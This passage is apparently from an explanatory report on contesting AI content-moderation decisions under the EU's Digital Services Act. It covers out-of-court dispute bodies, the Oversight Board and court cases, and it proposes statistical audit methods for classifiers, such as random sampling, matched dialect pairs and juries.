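Eleven certified out-of-court bodies now take disputes under Article 21. All are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*). Sullivan and colleagues say the idea drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which an outside dispute process made a simulated platform's decisions more accurate. But in that experiment the outside decision was binding, and complainants paid a fee that was refunded only if they won. The EU's bodies can't issue binding decisions and charge users nothing, so the result may not apply to them. Sullivan and colleagues think free disputes encourage quantity over quality. They work with a partnership of online platforms, which pay for the disputes, but their argument is reasonable.

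The best figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that covers Meta's platforms, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act* notes that the centre started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) counts more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the post or account material, so the centre ruled for the user by default. It saw the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

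| Dispute | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left a reported post up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% therefore mostly reflects posts that platforms failed to remove. For wrongful removals, the figure is 52%, and it varies by rule. The centre overturned 12 of 20 removals for violence and crime and 22 of 36 for dangerous organisations, the rules most likely to catch news reports on those subjects. The numbers of cases are very small, and the people who brought them had reason to think they would win.

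Some of the disputes came from organisations that look for hate speech in smaller languages. A Slovak group, digiQ, reported posts, nearly all in Slovak, that attacked Roma people, migrants and others. The centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases that could be reviewed. This fits the tests in which classifiers missed abuse outside English, but it can't show how much hate speech the platforms catch in Slovak, because digiQ chose posts that the platforms had left up.

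Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (November 2026) reports that disputes rose to 43,000 in the year to September. The centre overturned platforms' decisions in 74% of the cases in which it could review the content, up from 59%. The report's examples include satire that automated systems had removed. The mix of cases also changed, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that platforms got worse. Fraud became the largest category in the second half of the year, and the centre had overturned 80% of platforms' decisions in earlier cases about possible scams left online.

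Even 43,000 disputes is very few. On the Commission's figures, users contest about 2,000 decisions inside platforms for every one they bring to the centre. Many who do bring one never get a real review. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content during the year and received two. MyJoyOnline reported that YouTube had said it was committed to working with such bodies and had agreed to share disputed content.

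A platform may also leave its decision unchanged after a user wins an appeal. User Rights, another certified body, measured how often platforms ended up treating content as it had recommended. According to the DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, they did so 64.9% of the time overall, close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. RTÉ reported that, by August 2025, Meta had carried out around half of the Appeals Centre decisions to which it had responded. That rate is higher, but it excludes the decisions to which Meta gave no response.

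The Appeals Centre rules on each post under the platform's own policies, including exceptions based on human rights, and makes no general observations about policy in its decisions. If a classifier keeps mistaking quoted threats for real ones, a hundred newspapers could each win a dispute without anyone telling the platform to fix the classifier. The centre hopes its decisions will collectively reveal systemic risks, and it has sent examples to the European Commission. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better cooperation. It lists access to case information and the implementation of decisions among the five main problems.

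### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides very few cases, but it can consider issues beyond the post in dispute and make recommendations about rules, notices and enforcement. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post but may refuse its recommendations.

By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board and committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. Exploring feasibility commits a company to very little, so that percentage overstates the Board's influence. But some changes are real. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), written for Meta, reports that notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram after the Board asked for clearer notices about government requests. Notification rates approached 100% for content restricted under local law. The Board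 also agreed to examine, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts.

The Board could in principle make a recommendation about a classifier, for example that Meta test it on news reports that quote threats. This would help publishers who had never appealed. The newspaper can't count on it, because the Board chooses its own cases and would need to pick one like the newspaper's.

### Danny Mekić's missing account

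Courts can compel a platform to answer, as the Brazilian electoral court tried to do with Meta, but an ordinary user needs a legal claim first. Peers notes that courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA or only regulators can enforce it.

At least one national court has let a user rely on it. In October 2023, X made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find in search without telling him, and he learned of it from other users. Mekić had criticised a proposed EU law on detecting child abuse material, and X later explained that its systems had wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual exploitation. This looks like the confusion of use and mention that affects news reports, since the post discussed a crime without promoting it.

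In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the DSA, in part by failing to give Mekić a proper statement of reasons. In a separate case that month, the court found that data protection law also entitled him to information about the automated decision. The rulings establish that hiding an account from search can be a restriction that a platform has to explain, even when the account and its posts remain online.

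To win, Mekić needed followers who noticed the problem, a good knowledge of technology law and the willingness to spend about nine months on the dispute. The rulings did not require X to retest its classifier or look for other people it had wrongly hidden. There is also no evidence that a language model was involved.

In the United States, Mekić would probably have lost. No federal law gives users a general right to reasons or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what they remove, and the First Amendment protects much of their moderation. The Texas and Florida laws challenged in *Moody v. NetChoice* require platforms to explain removals, and the Texas law also requires them to hear appeals, normally within 14 business days. The Supreme Court didn't decide whether those requirements are constitutional. An American newspaper therefore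 depends mainly on the appeals platforms choose to offer and, on Meta's platforms, the Oversight Board.

### Demotions and delays that nobody appeals

Someone has to know about a decision to use any of these routes. Article 17 should ensure that people in the EU do know. Platforms also have to send copies of their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, which could show how often they report demoting posts. But Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed 353 million entries from its first 100 days in *The DSA's Transparency Database* and found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, above all X's. Platforms fill in the entries themselves, so a demotion that a platform never reports doesn't appear. An entry records whether the decision was automated, but not what kind of model made it, and it doesn't contain the post, so nobody can use it to check whether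 the decision was right.

Out-of-court bodies have handled few disputes about demotion so far. Appeals Centre Europe began to accept them only in March 2026, the last month covered by its detailed figures, so its 52% rate for removed posts does not cover demoted ones. The newspaper would also have to show the centre what it was disputing, which is difficult if its only evidence is a low view count.

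Appeals miss delays for a different reason. If a platform demotes the protest story at noon and a reviewer clears it 23 hours later, the restriction ends before most people would have finished an appeal. No decision is left to reverse, and the platform's records may show a flag that human review handled correctly.

Winning an appeal doesn't bring back the readers the newspaper lost. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, after which the newspaper might get its story restored and a strike removed from its record, which would protect its later posts. The code that X released in 2025 dropped posts from the main feed after 48 hours, so the restored story couldn't have returned there.

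## Ways to find errors that individual appeals miss

Facebook used to require people to go by the name on documents such as their driver's licence, and its automated systems suspended Native Americans with surnames like Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many appealed. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook gave Lance Brown Eyes his name back but did not change the systems. The community got the process changed only by going to the press.

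Meta did something similar with a cartoon it had added to a database for automatically removing copies of banned images. *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, a 2022 news article, reports that 215 people appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta kept the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board took up the case.

In an appeal, a reviewer checks whether the platform applied its rule correctly to one post. If the rule bans threats and has no exception for quotations, a careful reviewer may uphold the flag on a newspaper's protest story that quotes a threat, because the platform followed its rule. Appeals are also unlikely to reveal that a label is badly defined or that a model misreads a whole dialect.

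### Asking two questions about each post

*Who Should Set the Standards* (2025) shows how to tell whether a rule is bad or was badly applied. Ten Arab annotators judged each of 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, saying whether it broke Facebook's standards and, separately, what they personally thought of it. Their understanding of the standards clearly differed from the way Facebook had applied them.

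If most annotators think a post follows the rules, the platform has probably misread either the post or its own rule. If they think it breaks the rules but should stay up, they disagree with the rule. Because Facebook had deleted every post in the study, the results can't show how often it wrongly deletes Arabic posts.

A random audit could catch errors that nobody appealed, including demotions that nobody noticed. The platform would draw posts at random from everything people wrote in a language and have several members of the community answer both questions without seeing the classifier's labels.

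Auditors need to sample flagged and unflagged posts separately. In the base case from the first section, the classifier flagged 29,300 of a million posts, and 19,800 of those flags were wrong. A random sample of 1,000 flagged posts would contain about 680 mistakes. But only 500 of the 970,700 unflagged posts were violations, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged posts would probably contain one missed violation or none. To find more of them, auditors should sample extra posts that scored just below the threshold, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

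The platform could distort an audit by leaving out demoted posts or by choosing judges who tend to agree with it. Wisniak writes that most people who give feedback on models' safety are technical experts from wealthier backgrounds. Discord has been piloting a framework for consulting affected groups while it develops moderation tools, and that framework might help with recruiting judges.

### How many posts an audit needs

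Suppose auditors want to know whether a classifier wrongly flags 4% of permitted posts in one language and 2% in another. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the two rates are *p* and *q*, the number of permitted posts they need in each language is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²,

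where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 posts. The table assumes that three people judge each post and spend a minute on it.

| False positive rates | Permitted posts per language | Hours of judging per language |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 6% | 370 | 19 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 57 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,820 | 191 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 1,175 |

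The last row is relevant to platforms that act only on very high scores. These platforms wrongly flag few posts, and a gap between two small error rates is hard to detect even if one rate is double the other.

Auditors who care only about false positives can save most of this time. Nearly all unflagged posts are permitted, so the judges need to check only the flagged posts, plus about as many unflagged ones so that they can't guess which were flagged. At a 4% false positive rate, with 1% of posts breaking the rule, a sample of 1,150 posts would include about 57 flagged posts. Judging those and 57 unflagged posts would take under six hours, compared with 57 hours for the full sample.

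For a small language, finding enough posts may be harder than finding the time to judge them. With 300 permitted posts in each language, auditors could reliably detect a gap in error rates only if the rate in the second language were about 6.6% or more, over three times the rate in the first. The posts may also come from very few people. If 60 people wrote 19 posts each, and the classifier's errors on one person's posts have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,140 posts give only about as much information as 400 independent ones.

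Taking ten times as many posts from the larger language reduces the number needed from the smaller one to about 780. If 300 independent posts produce no wrong flags, the true rate is probably below 1%. The platform could also have people check every flagged post in the smaller language for a month, which would give it an actual count of that month's wrong flags rather than an estimate.

Outsiders often can't use any of these methods. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which covers Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, found that by restricting researchers' access to data, platforms make things worse for languages that already lacked data on online harms.

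### Changing only the dialect or the outlet

Testing matched pairs takes fewer texts. A speaker of a dialect rewrites a permitted post without changing its meaning, other speakers check that it sounds natural, and the auditors compare the classifier's verdicts on the two versions. Suppose the classifier flags 4% of the dialect versions and 2% of the standard ones, and when it flags a standard version, it also flags the dialect version three quarters of the time. About 590 pairs would then be enough, or 1,180 texts instead of 2,280. As in tests that swap the political side of a post, the auditors don't need to know the right verdict.

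The effect of the outlet is even easier to test, since nobody has to rewrite the text. The auditors could submit the protest story under the name of a national newspaper and then under that of a Tamil neighbourhood page. An outlet's record may reasonably affect a credibility rating, but it shouldn't determine whether a quotation is labelled incitement.

Most of the dialect tests described earlier used pairs of this kind, and the Oversight Board tested political speech by changing the country in otherwise similar requests. But those researchers tested models in isolation, which Wisniak distinguishes from testing the whole system, including thresholds, account histories and human reviewers. To test the system, auditors would have to publish the pairs from real accounts or get the platform to run them internally. Publishing hundreds of posts that quote threats could easily get the accounts suspended.

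A platform could close the gap by flagging more of the standard versions, so auditors should report both rates as well as the difference. The platform could also train its classifier on pairs auditors have published. Auditors could detect this by keeping some pairs secret, because the classifier would do worse on those than on the published ones.

### Complaints by newsrooms and language communities

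The 215 people who appealed over the cartoon were making the same complaint, but Meta handled each appeal separately. A platform could instead group successful appeals by image, label and language, and review the underlying entry or rule after, say, the fifth success. This is simple for a database of images but harder for a classifier, because a hundred newspapers that quote threats will all have written different headlines.

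Newsrooms could also group their own complaints. If twenty of them found that a platform had labelled their court reports as incitement, they could file one complaint asking the platform to retest the classifier on court reporting, correct it, and restore any similar posts it had demoted, including those of newsrooms that never complained. Most of the cost would be in the retest. Political groups could abuse the process by organising complaints against a rule that works, and a body close to a government could claim to speak for a whole language community. The platform should therefore respond to a group complaint by running an audit, and uphold the complaint only if the audit confirms the error.

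Existing schemes solve only part of the problem. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* proposes a trusted channel that gives disabled accounts of journalists and activists priority for human review that considers local context. This would have helped the Kansas Reflector, but it would still correct errors one account at a time.

Groups can also comment on the Oversight Board's cases. In the Board's *The Most Important Thing*, Angela Minayo of FeCoMo, a Kenyan content-moderation coalition, explains that the coalition commented on a case partly to show that the platforms' own systems can work. A single case can lead to a recommendation about a classifier. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two pieces of content and recommended that Meta audit the training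 data of its automated systems for hateful conduct and add examples with emojis in all languages.

That recommendation would make the systems flag more posts. Many organised groups represent the targets of abuse and have good reason to want this. A coalition of newsrooms would usually want fewer flags, and both sides can be right about the same classifier.

### Telling authors about demotions

People can't complain, alone or together, about a demotion they haven't noticed. European law already requires platforms to give a reason for a demotion, but not to disclose the classifier's label or score.

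A more useful notice would give the label, the policy text the model received, and the model version. If the newspaper learned that its story had been labelled "incitement" under a rule with no exception for quotations, it would know to complain about the rule. Newsrooms could also compare notices to find labels that keep recurring.

Sending notices takes almost no work, but the platform would also have to answer the replies. If people objected to 5% of the 29,300 flagged posts, it would have 1,465 more cases a day. Spammers could also use the notices to learn which version of an advertisement gets through. A platform could test the notices by sending them to a random half of the people whose posts were demoted, then comparing the two halves on how many wrong labels it corrected and how many offenders changed their wording to avoid detection.

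### Reasons that may not be the real ones

Kath and colleagues describe language models drafting explanations to users that refer to the platform's policy. Such an explanation can describe the policy correctly but misstate the reason for the decision, especially if a different classifier flagged the post and the language model received only the result.

Suppose the newspaper is told that its headline was labelled as a threat to a councillor, and it replies that the headline quotes someone else. That reply should settle the matter if the apparent threat caused the label. But if the combination of "protest" and "housing" caused it, the newspaper has rebutted a reason that played no part in the decision, and its next story may get the same label.

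The platform can check this explanation by deleting the quoted threat and scoring the rest of the story again. If the score falls from 0.62 to 0.10, the explanation was probably accurate. If it falls only to 0.58, something else was responsible. Deleting words can also change the score by making the text read oddly, so it would be better to try several rewrites. The newspaper can't run this check without access to the classifier.

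Even an inaccurate reason could help the newspaper if the platform had to restore the story once the newspaper refuted that reason, and couldn't substitute a new one. Courts sometimes hold public bodies to a similar standard. Without such a commitment, the explanation may mainly make people feel better. Vaccaro (2020), in *Configuration and control in social media systems*, found that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Platforms therefore shouldn't judge explanations by user satisfaction. A better test would be to give a random half of the people who appeal an explanation and see whether it helps those with good cases win more often.

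### What experiments on appeals have found

In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested different forms of appeal in a large online experiment. They measured whether participants thought the system was fair, accountable and trustworthy, and whether participants felt in control. None of the designs did better on these measures than offering no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but also questioned the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency.

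*AppealMod* (2023) points out that the scenarios in that experiment were hypothetical and nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a chance to complain doesn't make people happier with a decision that still goes against them, but it didn't test whether appeals that sometimes succeed would make people happier.

*AppealMod* tested a live appeals system in a four-month randomised experiment on a very large Reddit community. People who wanted to appeal a ban first had to answer extra questions, and everyone who finished got an individual reply from a human moderator. Many gave up, so moderators saw only about 30% of the initial appeals, but they granted roughly as many as in the comparison group. The extra step seems to save reviewers' time, but on a platform with many languages, an additional form in English could discourage people from groups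 that already rarely appeal.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues asked people from affected groups to design something better. In June 2020 they held nine workshops, three each with people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists, with an average of 3.7 participants each. One example they discussed was a mother who had posted the racist words a man shouted at her sons. Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes, clearly mistaking her quotation of racist abuse for abuse itself.

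The participants' designs had three main themes: representation for people like them, better communication, and compassion. One participant complained that Instagram tells people they have broken the guidelines without saying how to avoid it next time. The participants were small groups of volunteers who didn't build the systems they designed, so the workshops show what people want but didn't test whether it would reduce errors.

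Later research has also examined real appeals. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are studied activists, sex educators, LGBTQIA+ users and others who had used Instagram's and TikTok's automated appeals, and found loopholes that allowed for discrimination, fraud and scams. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites earlier research in which users complained of unclear instructions, no reply and no access to a person, and concludes that the design of an appeals process matters as well as its existence.

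### Who should sit on a jury

A platform could also use digital juries, in which a group of ordinary users reads a disputed post and the relevant rule, discusses them and votes. If juries kept clearing posts that a classifier had flagged under one rule, the platform would learn that the rule or the classifier's labels differed from what its users accept.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 93 American Facebook users. Each saw four decisions on posts that an earlier group had disagreed about. The survey randomly varied the outcome and attributed each decision to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants then answered questions about trust, fairness and related matters, which gave a total score between 5 and 25. Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7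 higher than juries. At the end, participants compared the four sources directly.

| Share of participants who named each as | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithms | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panels | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Juries of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best. Half of their participants thought algorithms were the most impartial, which may make it harder to recognise that a classifier is making contestable judgments. But whether participants agreed with the outcome mattered more than who had supposedly decided it.

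Participants read only a short description of a jury, and none met. Someone who had served on a jury, or whose own post was in dispute, might feel differently. The experiment also measured acceptance rather than accuracy, and an accurate process may be unpopular.

A randomly chosen jury may include nobody who speaks a given minority language. If 2% of a platform's users speak Tamil, a jury of twelve has a 78% chance of including no Tamil speakers. Drawing jurors from the community fixes that, but the platform then needs to know who belongs to it, and hostile users may pretend to be members. Members can also disagree, as the annotators did about reclaimed slurs. In that case the split is the jury's most useful result, and a platform could treat it as a reason not to punish the author.

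### Sending disagreements to people

Platforms could look for such splits automatically by running each flagged post through a second model or a reworded prompt and sending it to a person if the verdicts differed. In the earlier example of 29,300 flags, suppose the second model cleared 40% of the 19,800 wrong flags and 10% of the 9,500 correct ones. Reviewers would receive 7,920 + 950 = 8,870 posts, which is within their capacity of 10,000 a day, so the backlog would stop growing.

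But both models would wrongly flag the same 11,880 posts, and no person would review them. These errors are the most likely to come from training text or assumptions about harm that the models share, so a platform that reviews only disagreements will mostly correct random errors and keep the value-laden ones. The reviewers could check another 1,130 posts, and the platform could use that capacity for a random sample of posts on which the models agree. A platform that wanted less review work could choose two nearly identical models, which would seldom disagree.

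Disagreement is also useful earlier, when developers label training examples. Kath and colleagues describe work by Horych (2025), in which three language models labelled texts for media bias and the majority answer became the label. This saved a great deal of human work, but the label didn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one. Keeping the votes would take almost no extra effort and would let developers send split cases to people who know the dialect or politics involved.

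### Testing again after every change

An audit describes the classifier as it was on the day of the test. The platform may later change the model, the prompt or the threshold, and its supplier may update the model without announcing it. Palla and colleagues suggested a change log for prompts. A similar log would cover all of these changes, and the platform would rerun a fixed set of test posts after each entry.

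When a platform replaces a classifier, it should count changed verdicts as well as errors. Suppose the old model wrongly flags 23 of the 1,140 permitted posts in a language and the new one also wrongly flags 23, but only ten posts are the same. The false positive rate is unchanged, but the new model flags 13 permitted posts that the old one allowed. If most of those 13 are court reports, newsrooms have a new problem that doesn't show up in the overall rate.

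Rerunning a model on a few thousand posts takes little compute. The main risk is that developers will tune the model to the test set, so they need to add fresh posts from time to time, and someone has to judge those posts. Outsiders would also need the log to include prompts, which X left out of its published code.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board had asked for some of these measures soon after Meta announced its move to more advanced AI in March 2026. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in smaller languages. They also called for regular audits of actual performance and urged Meta to publish how well its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones.

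On October 1, the Oversight Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board asked how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, which cases platforms should send to people, and how to audit the models. It also asked about smaller languages, images and audio, and what to tell users who appeal. It plans to publish guidance for the whole industry but doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

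The guidance will draw partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. This access could be valuable because outsiders have had to rely on Meta's own figures. But the Board doesn't say in its announcement whether it can submit its own posts and see the scores, which a test with matched pairs would require. Confidentiality also limits what others can check. If the Board reports that the system treats Tamil fairly, Tamil speakers will want to know how many posts it tested and who judged them.

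CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against antisemitism online, published a submission in October that is mostly about hate that moderation misses. One example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with text that uses a juice box emoji as code for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". An audit that counted only wrongful flags would not record missing that video as an error. CyberWell also asks whether language models will enforce rules consistently in usernames, comments and audio, and against accounts with many followers.

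### Secrets, evasion and cost

Auditors can measure a classifier's error rate in a language such as Tamil by sending it posts and checking its verdicts, without learning how it works. A few thousand verdicts are probably far too few to copy a large commercial model. Companies can fairly object that publishing a model's weights would expose trade secrets, but this is a weak objection to publishing its error rates. Auditors may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see prompts and thresholds, though the agreement should still let them publish the sample size, method and results.

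Evasion is a more serious concern, because spammers can use demotion notices to test their wording. Delaying the notices would slow them down, but a newspaper needs to know within hours. Platforms could send immediate, detailed notices to established accounts, vaguer ones to new accounts, and none for spam. This would favour established publishers over new ones, including witnesses who open an account to post one video. Random audits don't help spammers evade the classifier, because the auditors never tell authors which posts they checked.

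Judging 1,140 posts takes 57 hours, so auditing one rule in each of the roughly 80 languages that Meta says it covered before the change would take about 4,560 hours. At $20 an hour, the rate Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues paid their workshop participants, that comes to about $91,000. Recruiting and training the judges would cost more than that, and finding enough of them in the smallest languages might be slow. Even several times this amount is small for Meta, and well below the fine it received in Brazil. A forum with two volunteer moderators couldn't afford it, but if it uses the same open guard model as a hundred other forums, they could share one audit of the model and each check only their own prompt and threshold.
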